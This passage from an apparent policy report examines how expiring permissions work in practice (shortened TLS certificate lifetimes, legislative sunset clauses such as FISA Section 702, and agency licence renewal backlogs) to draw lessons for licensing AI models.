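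CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), proposed by Clint Wilson of Apple, set the schedule that ends at 47 days. The certificate authorities voted 25 to 0 for it, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers voted yes. At least six of the authorities that voted yes, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, had voted no in 2019. The 2020 episode probably helped, since it had shown that a no vote had little effect. The proposal still drew a good deal of argument. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, a post for the authority DigiCert, calls it "hotly contested" and notes that it went through several versions.

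TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained, gave the most concrete objection. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes it as calling the cut from 100 days to 47 "too drastic", because sites that fail to automate renewal might give up encryption and return to plain HTTP. Browsers show a fairly mild address-bar warning for an unencrypted site but a full-page warning for one with an expired certificate. A small site that keeps missing renewals could therefore look safer to visitors if it had no certificate.

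Shortening the maximum lifetime of a permission doesn't affect permissions already granted. Sleevi's proposal would have applied to new certificates from April 2020, but 825-day certificates issued just before then would have lasted until mid-2022. A new certificate also doesn't always involve a new check. In 2019, after checking that a customer controlled a domain, an authority could reuse that proof for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so browsers could be relying on a check four and a half years old. The 2025 schedule eventually cuts the reuse period to 10 days, so the check behind a 47-day certificate can then be at most 57 days old.

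### Keys left in the wrong hands

*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) has the best measurements of what shorter lifetimes would achieve. A stale certificate is one that hasn't expired but no longer matches the facts. Most are harmless, because the site's owner still holds the key. The researchers counted three kinds of cases in which somebody else held it.

The simplest case is a stolen key. Researchers downloaded the certificate authorities' revocation lists every day for six months and found about 286,000 certificates revoked for key compromise. More than 65% of these came from one breach at the hosting company GoDaddy in late 2021.

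After a domain changes hands, its previous owner can also impersonate the site if they still hold a valid certificate for it. The researchers compared 5 billion publicly logged certificates with the registration dates of .com and .net domains. They found 7.7 million certificates, covering 3.6 million domains, that were issued before a new registration and expired after it.

Many sites also use a content delivery network, a company that serves their pages from computers around the world and often holds their certificates and keys. When a site leaves, the company still has a working key. The researchers checked domain records daily for three months to see which sites had left Cloudflare, the largest of these companies, and found 854,000 certificates that Cloudflare could still have used.

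The researchers had no data on whether anyone misused a key. Cloudflare has little reason to impersonate former customers. But in a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owners, about 1% had links to malware or malicious web addresses during the relevant period, so malicious actors probably held some of the keys. The counts are lower bounds because they cover one delivery network and only some changes of ownership.

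Ma and colleagues then capped the certificate lifetimes in their data at a given maximum and recalculated how many days the wrong party would have held a working key. The table gives the reduction in those days.

| Maximum lifetime | Domain changed hands | Site left Cloudflare | Key compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 days | 35.8% | 45.3% | 44.3% |
| 90 days | 86.7% | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| 45 days | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.6% |

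The paper is inconsistent about the 90-day result. Its abstract and conclusion roughly match the table, but its introduction gives a lower range, a reduction of 29–67%. Even that would be a large gain from changing only the certificate lifetime.

A 90-day limit would do less to reduce how often the problem arises. It would prevent at most 56% of the cases where a domain changed hands, 49.5% of those where a site left Cloudflare, and only about 1% of the key compromises. Nearly all the recorded compromises occurred within 90 days of issue, when a 90-day certificate would still have been valid. Most of those records come from the GoDaddy breach, so other key thefts might follow a different pattern. Still, a shorter term for any permission mostly limits how long a failure lasts. It prevents the failure only if the permission would have expired before the event that calls for withdrawing it.

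Ma and colleagues presented their findings to the CA/Browser Forum in October 2024, and the ballot that set the 47-day limit cites their paper.

A later study suggests that few compromised certificates would be withdrawn if this depended on the organisations using them. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) matched private keys that had leaked onto public code-sharing sites with the certificates they belonged to. According to daily.dev, a news aggregator, they found about a million leaked keys, more than 40,000 of which belonged to 140,000 certificates. Only 2,622 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025, and most of the rest had presumably expired. The researchers sent 4,300 emails to 600 organisations about the valid ones, and 9% responded. They then contacted the certificate authorities, which dealt with nearly all of them, though 84 were still valid in January 2026.

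### Renewal without people

An administrator who renews a certificate once a year can manage with a calendar reminder. A 47-day limit would require about eight renewals a year for every certificate, so shorter lifetimes became practical only after software could renew certificates automatically.

Most automated renewals use a protocol called ACME. A program on the website's server asks the authority for a certificate, and the authority sends back a random value. The program puts that value where only someone in control of the domain could put it, such as a particular page on the site or the domain's public address records. The authority checks that the value is there and matches, then issues the certificate without anyone at either end having to approve it. By the time of the 2023 study, three automated authorities, Let's Encrypt, Google Trust Services and cPanel, already limited their certificates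 to 90 days.

Automation makes much shorter terms possible. Langley, the Chrome engineer who criticised revocation checks, proposed in 2011 that certificates should last only a few days. APNIC quotes him as saying that to revoke a certificate, one would then "just stop renewing it". People who thought revocation worth keeping resisted the idea. In a 2015 exchange over a ballot on short-lived certificates, Robin Alden of the certificate authority Comodo complained that critics were treating revocation as worthless because it was imperfect. Smith (2015), in *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, replied that this badly misrepresented his argument.

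In 2023, the Forum created a category for short-lived certificates, which authorities don't have to revoke. Their maximum lifetime was 10 days and later fell to seven. Let's Encrypt's founder Josh Aas announced in *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025* (2025) that it would offer short-lived certificates alongside its 90-day ones. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, made them generally available in January 2026 (*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Each lasts 160 hours, so a site needs at least 55 a year.

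In 2026 most of the web is still far from that. SSLInsights' *CA/Browser Forum's 47-Day Certificate Roadmap* confirms that the 200-day limit took effect in March, and Let's Encrypt is moving from 90 days to 45, ahead of the 2029 deadline. Certbot, a widely used renewal program from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), now supports the six-day certificates. But Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that site owners have to choose them and that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. Let's Encrypt recommends them to sites with fully automated renewal, which excludes the sites TWCA was worried about.

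APNIC objects to the cut from 90 days to 45 for the same reason it objects to slow revocation lists. It sees little difference between 90 days, 45 and even seven against a fast attack. But this objection doesn't apply to the former domain owners and hosting companies that Ma and colleagues counted, who keep a working key for months without doing anything.

### What the automatic test leaves out

An ACME renewal checks only whether the applicant controls the domain, so a shop that takes money and never sends the goods can renew its certificate as easily as a bank can. The refusal rate *s* is therefore high for applicants who have lost the domain and close to zero for those who keep it and misuse it.

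Certificate expiry stops a thief who has copied a site's private key only if the site also changes the key. Under Langley's proposal, a site would replace its certificate every few days but could keep the same key. Certificates are public, so the thief could download each new one and keep impersonating the site. Certbot creates a new key at each renewal by default, which shuts out even an undetected thief, provided the thief no longer has access to the server.

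Automation, which Ma and colleagues call "a double-edged sword", can also renew a permission that ought to end. Someone who plans to sell a domain would probably not renew its certificate by hand, but a program will renew it even the day before the sale, leaving the seller with a working key for another full term.

### When certificates expired by accident

Certificates that nobody renewed in time have caused several large outages. On 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in Ericsson software that managed mobile data connections. In Britain, customers of O2 and of smaller brands on its network lost mobile data for about a day, and in Japan, SoftBank's customers lost service for several hours. Engineers restored service by taking the affected versions out of use.

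On 4 May 2019, Firefox disabled users' add-ons because a certificate in the chain behind their signatures had expired. Mozilla signs these small extensions so that Firefox can reject malicious ones. Users lost ad blockers and password managers. In Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for anonymous browsing, the failure turned off NoScript, which blocks potentially dangerous code on web pages. Failing closed removed a protection from people who may have depended on it. Mozilla first sent out a new certificate through a system it normally used for experiments, because that was quicker than a new release, and then published corrected versions of the browser.

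On 9 March 2025, apps stopped recognising second-generation Chromecasts and the Chromecast Audio, which play video or music from a phone, as trusted devices because a ten-year certificate used to verify them had expired. Google began releasing a fix within days, but owners who had reset their devices in the meantime had to take further steps.

The limits on website certificates didn't cover any of these incidents, and none involved a short-lived certificate failing to renew. The Chromecast certificate was long-lived, expiring a decade after Google launched the product. Sleevi's 2019 proposal argued for shorter terms on the grounds that site owners often forget how or when to replace a certificate that lasts for years. Frequent renewal also tests the replacement process regularly.

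Short lifetimes carry the opposite risk, that a brief fault anywhere in the renewal process will stop a working service. Langley thought that a six-hour outage at a certificate authority would not matter, but that an outage of days would. A site that renews a 160-hour certificate halfway through its life has a little over three days to deal with a failed renewal. That is enough for most faults, but a longer outage at Let's Encrypt would take down every site that used these certificates and had no second authority ready.

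In all three outages, the repair depended on having another way to reach the product. Mozilla could still send data to Firefox after the add-on certificate had expired, and Google could still update the Chromecasts. A designer who makes a permission fail closed should make sure that a renewal can still get through after the permission has lapsed.

### Why expiry worked on the web

Expiry succeeded where revocation had struggled partly because the check is so simple. The browser compares the date in the certificate with the clock on the user's device, which takes no network connection that an attacker could block. The website can't change that clock, and it can't change the date without breaking the authority's signature. Authorities, however, can falsify the start date. According to the 2019 proposal, some members of the Forum backdated certificates to avoid rules that applied from a certain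 day. Browser makers again responded with a shorter maximum lifetime, which makes a backdated certificate expire sooner.

Let's Encrypt also renews certificates for free, and a program can pass the test in seconds. The test has a clear result, so the authority doesn't have to weigh evidence or confront a customer. In the DigiCert and Entrust cases, the authorities hesitated to revoke certificates because doing so meant deliberately breaking customers' sites. With expiry, an applicant who no longer controls the domain fails the test, and nobody has to decide to cut the site off.

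Finally, the browser makers could impose the limit on issuers that didn't want it, because their browsers could reject any certificate that exceeded it. The browser makers lost a vote on the limit in 2019 and imposed it a year later anyway. An AI regulator usually has no such control over a licensed company's servers.

The renewal test is the hardest part to carry over to AI. A regulator could automate a check that a licensed company still controls its servers, or that it is running the same model as before, and repeat it every week at little cost. But a person would have to judge afresh at every renewal whether the model is still safe enough to run.

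## Whether laws with an end date lapse

A program can renew a web certificate, but renewing most laws with an end date takes a vote. Lawyers call the provision that sets the date a sunset clause. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) reports that English statutes contained sunset clauses by 1500. Legislatures now attach them to tax cuts, surveillance powers, licensing boards and emergency measures. Because people decide each renewal, the history of these laws gives some idea of how often a human grantor refuses one.

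### Counts of laws that expired

In *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, studied temporary laws in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Most of them had expired, he reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, although many scholars had assumed that legislatures renew such laws almost automatically. Temporary laws had also become more common, rising from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the 19th.

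A law in this count may have expired without the Knesset refusing to renew it. Israel's first temporary law, in 1949, let the Speaker take over the president's powers while the president was abroad, and a law like that needs no renewal once the trip is over. The refusal rate *s* covers only renewals that the grantor ought to refuse, so most temporary laws could expire even if *s* were close to zero.

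*The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) describes temporary measures in Israel that did not expire. A state of emergency was declared in 1948, and the Knesset has extended it every year since. A measure that let security guards take their work guns home had lasted five years by 2020, and a minister could extend it alone. A law that let the security service track phones during the COVID-19 pandemic initially had a 21-day term, but the Knesset later extended it to January 2021. Bar-Siman-Tov's team found 68 temporary laws whose wording left it unclear when they would end.

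Governments that put end dates on nearly all their laws and rules seem to renew most of them. In Australia, rules that ministers and agencies make under an Act expire after ten years unless the law exempts them or the government defers the date. Molloy and colleagues report that a review found the system effective overall, but a department can remake an expiring rule in much the same words. A count of expired rules would include the old version even though people must still obey the new one. Hesse and some other German states put end dates on most of their laws in the early 2000s, and they too appear to have usually renewed them. Klein (2024) gives a likely reason in *New Directions for Israel's Regulation Policy*. Many rules are necessary, so a government that lacks the staff to review them passes them again.

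Texas reviews whole agencies, each of which closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The agency first evaluates itself. Staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission then assess its performance, its costs and whether the state needs it, and the commission holds public hearings, as the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) explains. In several hundred reviews since the late 1970s, the legislature has closed about 40 agencies and moved the work of about 50 more to other bodies. Counting those transfers as lapses more than doubles the total, though the work usually continued under another name.

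The pattern is similar in other states. Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* found that legislatures in several states let most of the agencies and statutes under review continue, many with changes. Baugus and Bose see the reviews mainly as a bargaining tool that gives part-time legislators some influence over agencies that otherwise answer to the governor. Legislators can also use the reviews to bargain over unrelated matters. In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presided over the Texas senate, held up the renewal of the board that licenses the state's doctors to force a special session on other bills. The governor called the session, and the legislature renewed the board.

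In *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt instead examined whether US states grew richer after adopting sunset laws. Using data from 1963 to 2022, they compared states that adopted them with states that had not, and separated three kinds: end dates on agencies, end dates on individual rules, and resets of the rulebook led by a governor. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports an average gain of about 27% in economic output per person, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. For agency sunsets, the Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27 to 60%. Among the states with end dates on rules, only Tennessee showed a clear gain, of about $3,000 per person.

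It is hard to believe that a procedure that leaves most agencies in place produced a 27% gain. Quandt reports that the average gain shrank meaningfully after he and Jones excluded states without a good match, and that some groups of states showed no gain or a loss. The study also measures growth, so it can't show how often anything lapsed. Tennessee's rules expire within about a year unless the legislature renews them. The Cicero Institute, where Quandt works, calls this uniquely stringent, but the legislature usually renews a year's rules together in a few large bills.

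Whole rulebooks rarely lapse, but Idaho's did in 2019. The legislature adjourned without passing the yearly bill that keeps the state's administrative rules in force, because the two chambers disagreed over who should control the process. The governor reissued most of the rules as temporary ones and dropped the rest. The lapse did lead to a real review, but the executive conducted it rather than the legislature.

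### Surveillance powers that outlived their laws

A surveillance power is more like an AI permission than an agency or a tax cut is, because it lets an organisation do something that would otherwise be illegal. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, made it much easier for the FBI to obtain business records with a secret court order. The National Security Agency (NSA) later used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the section several times, let it lapse for a day or two in 2015, then revived it in a form that ended the bulk collection.

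On 15 March 2020 section 215 lapsed again, and this time Congress never revived it. Both chambers had voted for a renewal, but in different versions, and House leaders cancelled the final vote after President Trump threatened a veto. The NSA had already shut down the reduced phone-records programme in 2019, so the agencies lost less when the section lapsed. The FBI could also keep using the old power for offences committed before the lapse and in investigations that had already begun, which can stay open for decades when they concern a foreign spy service.

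Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act matters far more to the agencies. It lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a court order for each target, and they had 349,823 targets in 2025. Congress enacted it in 2008 and renewed it repeatedly. In April 2026, House leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that Trump wanted, and Congress settled for an extension to 30 April, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Congress then extended it for six more weeks, with the House voting 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). The section lapsed for the first time on 12 June.

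People disagree about what caused the lapse. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes it to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, after which Democratic support collapsed. The privacy group EPIC, in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms, mainly a requirement that officials get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. Both accounts can be true, since a dispute over warrants had already narrowed the majority.

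The collection continued after the law lapsed. A special court approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, and it had done so three months earlier, in March. A transition clause keeps any order already issued in force until its own end date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Companies must still hand over data and are still protected from lawsuits for doing so, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The court ruled in 2008 that similar wording kept orders enforceable after an earlier law expired. One advocacy group calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

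Congress had put an end date on the power to issue new approvals, but the existing approval ran past that date. When browser makers shortened certificate lifetimes, certificates already issued also kept their old expiry dates. A law that ends a regulator's power to license AI models would likewise leave existing licences in force unless it also ended them.

By early December 2026, Congress had still not restored the section. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that members of both parties wanted to do so before the new Congress took office, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. The transition clause had given them nine months to debate while the collection continued. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept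 any risk that Congress could have avoided.

An end date can also lead lawmakers to restrict a power without ending it. When Congress renewed section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches of Americans' data. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had those procedures before Congress acted, so the deadline probably explains only part of the drop.

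### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives US presidents extra powers during an emergency they declare. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The first emergency declared under the Act, over the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979, is still in force, along with several dozen others. Executive Order 13222, which kept export controls in force after their statute lapsed in 2001, also relied on an emergency that presidents renewed year after year.

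The president both holds emergency powers and renews them, and a renewal takes a page of text. The law requires Congress to consider each emergency every six months, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, but the Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in 1983. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed the resolution. When Congress voted to end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, President Biden signed the resolution, but the White House had already announced that it would end the emergency the following month.

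Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency expires by default, but in practice it lasts until a president chooses not to renew it. An AI licence would work the same way if the agency that used the model also approved the licence's renewal.

### Short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other or with the government. It had a ten-year term and lapsed on 30 September 2025, despite wide support, including from the White House and both parties.

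Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, is the main obstacle to a long renewal. He refuses to support one without an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports. The amendment has little to do with sharing attack data. Congress has instead renewed the law for short periods in bills that fund the government. It revived the law on 12 November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). The law then lapsed again until 3 February. The bill that revived it also covered the period since the original expiry, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes, so companies that had kept sharing during the gaps were protected retroactively.

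The law is due to expire again on 11 December 2026. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) reports that 35 business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal, partly because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. The House version of the defence bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version doesn't.

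These lapses changed less than the law's supporters had feared. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share attack data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have put off new participants. This fits the argument of *After the sunset* that a temporary law can shape how organisations behave after it expires. Companies had spent ten years building systems and habits for sharing, and most expected Congress to restore the law.

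A short extension keeps the permission in force without anyone having to defend it on its merits. It is also easy to vote for, because the permission would otherwise lapse within days. But short extensions make planning harder for the holder, and the repeated deadlines take up time legislators could have spent on a review. Daniel wanted a medium-term renewal so that Congress would have time to update the law for AI.

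### Spending after the authority has ended

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. One law authorises the spending, often for a fixed number of years, and a yearly law then provides the money. House rules forbid funding a programme whose authorisation has expired, but the House routinely waives them, and the yearly law alone makes the spending legal.

The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, counted 1,264 authorisations that had expired before the 2024 budget year. Congress still provided $516 billion that year for activities whose authorisations had expired. The largest item was veterans' medical care, whose authorisation expired in 1998. Some of the money went to programmes that are still wanted, such as veterans' hospitals, and in many cases only the spending authorisation had ended while the agency's other legal powers remained. Even so, the spending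 shows that an expiry date has little effect if whoever controls the money can ignore it.

### Britain's list of 600 laws

When Britain left the European Union, it kept thousands of EU rules as domestic law. In September 2022 the government introduced a bill under which most of them would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. Officials first had to find them all, and the official count rose from about 2,400 to well over 4,000 as departments and archivists found more. Any law they missed would have lapsed without anyone considering it.

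In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, abandoned the general expiry date. The final Act instead listed about 600 laws to revoke, many of them already obsolete, and kept the rest unless ministers later changed them. Badenoch argued that the deadline had made officials concentrate on preserving laws instead of reforming them. Supporters of the original plan saw her decision as a retreat.

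This replaced default expiry with revocation, so an overlooked law would now stay in force. The government switched because it couldn't review thousands of rules in 15 months and wasn't willing to let unknown ones lapse. The bill's opponents had warned about gaps in protections for workers, consumers and the environment.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Iran's relief from United Nations sanctions did expire, in September 2025. The Security Council had lifted the sanctions under the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, in a resolution that included an unusual way to restore them, known as snapback. Any state in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to continue the relief.

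Normally a proposal to impose sanctions needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members, and Russia or China could have blocked one. Under snapback, continuing the sanctions relief needed nine votes and no veto, so Britain, France or the United States could end it with a veto.

Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the snapback provision was itself due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got only four votes, so it failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

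Iran, Russia and China consider this outcome legally void. They argue that the three European states had no right to use snapback because those states had broken their own commitments under the agreement and skipped its dispute procedure. The Europeans reply that they had started that procedure in 2020, and that Iran had by then gone far beyond the agreed limits on enriching uranium. The European Union reimposed its sanctions within days, while Russia and China said they would not treat the UN measures as binding.

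The voting rule worked as its drafters intended, but each country enforces sanctions through its own ports and banks, so a government that denies the relief has ended can keep trading. An international agreement on AI could use the same rule to stop one state from blocking a withdrawal, but it would face the same difficulty if the computers were in a state that disputed the result.

### The case for and against temporary laws

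Scholars disagree about whether legislatures should use end dates at all. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that temporary laws should be the rule rather than the exception in certain areas, including the response to newly recognised risks. Legislators know little about a new risk, and an end date lets them act early and decide again once they know more. It can also give companies that want the law renewed a reason to provide evidence for renewal, as Gersen's study of a 2002 law on terrorism insurance illustrates.

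Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, takes the opposite view and argues for a presumption against temporary laws. Supporters of sunsets expect each renewal to make legislators face a law's full cost, but Kysar's main objection is that Congress enforces its own budget rules and can change or waive them whenever they get in the way. Temporary tax cuts look cheaper in official estimates because the estimates stop at the end date, and Congress then renews the cuts. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen minor tax provisions had end dates. By 2010, an official list of tax provisions due to expire over the following decade had 251 entries.

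Kysar also thinks that end dates do harm. Interest groups have to keep lobbying and donating to save a benefit that might expire, which gives legislators a reason to prefer short terms. Businesses can't plan around a law that may lapse. For AI, this suggests that very short licences could reward the companies with the largest lobbying budgets. However, Kysar's presumption against end dates is weaker for emergencies and experiments, where she expects less of this behaviour. She and Gersen therefore disagree less about a new technology than about taxes.

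Another dispute is over whether an end date makes a law easier to pass. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* includes an analysis by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009, and reports qualified support for the idea. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) ran an experiment in which 1,639 American adults read proposed laws with or without a sunset clause. The clause didn't raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but had no such effect on conservatives' acceptance of liberal laws.

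In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked Jewish Israelis whether to let the security service use physical force when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects. Making the measure temporary raised approval when the temporary version was offered as a compromise. People were also more willing to extend the measure if they read that it was already in force, even though they were not told whether it had worked.

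The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and no real policy depended on their answers. Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on *s*. If an end date helps a doubtful permission win approval, and people are then more willing to renew it because it already exists, expiry could lead to more bad permissions than a simple yes-or-no vote at the start. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that members of the Knesset had openly said they would oppose a law if it were permanent but accept it as a temporary one.

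### What predicts a real lapse

The best predictor of whether a law lapses seems to be how many people can block its renewal. A president who can renew an emergency alone will keep it for as long as it is useful. Renewing Section 702 required both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, and a single committee chair could hold up renewal of the cybersecurity law. Any of five countries could veto continued sanctions relief for Iran.

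But more opportunities to block a renewal also mean more lapses for reasons unrelated to the permission. The lapses in Congress came from disputes over warrants, an appointment and a speech amendment, and none followed a review that found the power unnecessary. Motsenok and colleagues cite case studies of counterterrorism laws with similar results. Legislators often extended these laws without further debate, and when one did end, the cause was usually something outside politics rather than the sunset clause. An AI licence that several bodies had to renew would be more likely to lapse whether the model was dangerous or safe.

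Legislators may also find it easier to let a power lapse when little will stop immediately. By 2020 the main programme under section 215 had already closed, and section 702 had nine months of court approval left. A generous transition clause can therefore make a formal lapse more likely but less consequential. Two surveillance laws are weak evidence for this, but the veterans' hospitals and the British reversal also support it, since governments avoided a lapse that would have caused immediate harm.

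Klein argues that an end date prompts a real reassessment only if politicians will spend time and political capital on it and a body has enough expert staff to examine the rule properly. Both conditions are harder to meet when there are more renewals. A regulator with a few dozen AI models to license could examine each one before its end date. If it also had to renew a separate permission for every AI agent that a large company runs, it would probably approve them in bulk, as Tennessee's legislature does with its rules.

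## How licensing agencies handle renewal

Agencies that license power plants, factories and medicines are a closer model for an AI regulator than a legislature is. They deal with one holder at a time, employ specialists and have to give reasons when they refuse. Most US federal agencies license under the same provision, section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It slows revocation and keeps a licence from expiring while the agency considers renewal.

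### Section 558(c)

The first half of the provision in the U.S. Code's *Imposition of sanctions; determination of applications for licenses* (2017) applies to revocation. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing which facts might justify doing so. It must also give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A regulator that found a dangerous flaw in an AI model could probably rely on the safety exception, though the company might challenge that in court.

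The second half is a continuation rule. If the holder has filed a complete renewal application on time, a licence for a continuing activity "does not expire until the application has been finally determined by the agency". A company that has met the requirements therefore doesn't have to shut down because officials are slow. The provision requires agencies to decide within a reasonable time but sets no specific deadline or penalty for delay.

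Agencies set their own filing deadlines. The US nuclear regulator's rule, eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, requires most licensees to apply at least 30 days before expiry and sets an earlier deadline for power plants. If the holder applies on time, the licence stays in force until the agency decides. Otherwise, it ends on its expiry date unless the agency has already renewed it.

### Water permits that outlast their term

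Factories, power stations and sewage works in the US need a permit to discharge pollutants into rivers and lakes. Permits under this programme, the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES), last at most five years, according to eCFR's *Duration of permits*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues some, and most states issue their own. EPA explains that a holder that wants to continue must apply at least 180 days before expiry, and that the old permit stays in force if the authority doesn't decide in time. EPA's rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Continuation of expiring permits* (2025), gives "time or resource constraints" as an example of why a new permit might be late.

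EPA's *FY 2024 End of Year NPDES Individual State-Issued Existing Permit Backlog* (2024) lists 42,608 state permits for individual sites. On 1 October 2024, 9,369 of them, or 22%, were overdue. EPA had itself issued another 764 such permits, and 252 of those, or 33%, were overdue (EPA, 2024). Both counts understate the backlog, because EPA counts a permit as overdue only if the authority hasn't replaced it within 180 days of expiry (*NPDES Permit Status Reports*). With five-year terms, about 8,500 of the state permits come up for renewal each year, so the states' backlog amounts to a little over a year's work.

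States differ greatly in how many permits they renew late. Indiana was late with 10 of its 1,132 permits, Wisconsin with 982 of 1,217 and Colorado with 299 of 365. They all work under the same federal five-year limit, so staffing and management probably explain much of the difference. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes an EPA spokesperson who had urged Colorado to reduce its backlog and noted that the state had obtained more resources. Reducing a backlog can be slow. Oregon DEQ's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) recounts that the state's environmental agency agreed in November 2018 to make large reductions within ten years. Six years later, 56% of its individual permits were still overdue.

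Authorities can also issue a general permit, which covers a whole class of sites on the same conditions. This saves reviewers' time, but one late renewal affects every site in the class. EPA's *FY 2025 End of Year NPDES State-Issued General Permit Covered Facility Backlog* (2025) reports 47,467 sites operating under overdue general permits. California had 19,728 of them, covered by 16 permits. If a regulator licensed AI agents by class, one late renewal could likewise affect every agent in the class.

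A permit can stay in force for decades after its end date. Merrimack Station, a coal-fired power plant in New Hampshire, received a five-year permit in 1992, and its owner applied to renew it on time. In 2011 EPA published a draft replacement, having found that the plant's hot water had "caused, or contributed to, appreciable harm" to fish in the river. The final version came out in May 2020, 23 years after the old permit's end date. The plant's owners and two environmental groups then appealed against different parts of it. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire explained in *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Granite Shore Power LLC* (2020) that the disputed parts of the 1992 permit would stay in force until those appeals ended.

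EPA attributed the delay partly to new temperature data and to a change in how the plant operated. These were good reasons to revise the permit, but they also postponed the revision while the oldest conditions stayed in force. An AI regulator could easily face the same problem, since a company may change its model or researchers may publish a better safety test several times while a renewal is pending.

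The holder of a continued permit has little reason to complain about a delay in renewal, so any pressure usually comes from outsiders. *Order on Defendant International Paper Company's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (Woodcock, 2006) describes a paper mill in Maine that kept discharging under a 1985 permit for nearly two decades after its owner applied to renew it. An environmental group sued in 2005, arguing that the mill had no valid permit.

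Continuation also favours existing holders over newcomers. EPA's general permit for rainwater that runs off industrial sites expired on 28 February 2026, before the agency had replaced it. Sites that already had coverage kept it automatically, but new sites couldn't get coverage because the agency has no power to admit them to an expired permit. EPA promised not to take action against new sites that notified it first and followed the old conditions, but warned that this was not a permit. If a general licence for AI models expired in the same way, established developers could carry on, while a new competitor would have only an official's promise not to prosecute.

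The rule still has a strong defence, because without it more than 9,000 plants and sewage works would have had to close or break the law over a backlog in processing renewals. The old conditions also remain binding, so the environmental groups in New Hampshire could sue Merrimack's owners for allegedly violating them. But a five-year term only guarantees that the holder will apply for renewal, and the date of the review depends on the agency's workload.

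### Two ways to end a drug's approval

Drug regulators sometims approve a medicine for a serious disease before anyone has shown conclusively that it works, on condition that the company finishes the research afterwards. The European Union and the United States both allow this, but only the European approvals expire. An AI regulator that licensed a model before all the safety evidence was in would be taking a similar risk.

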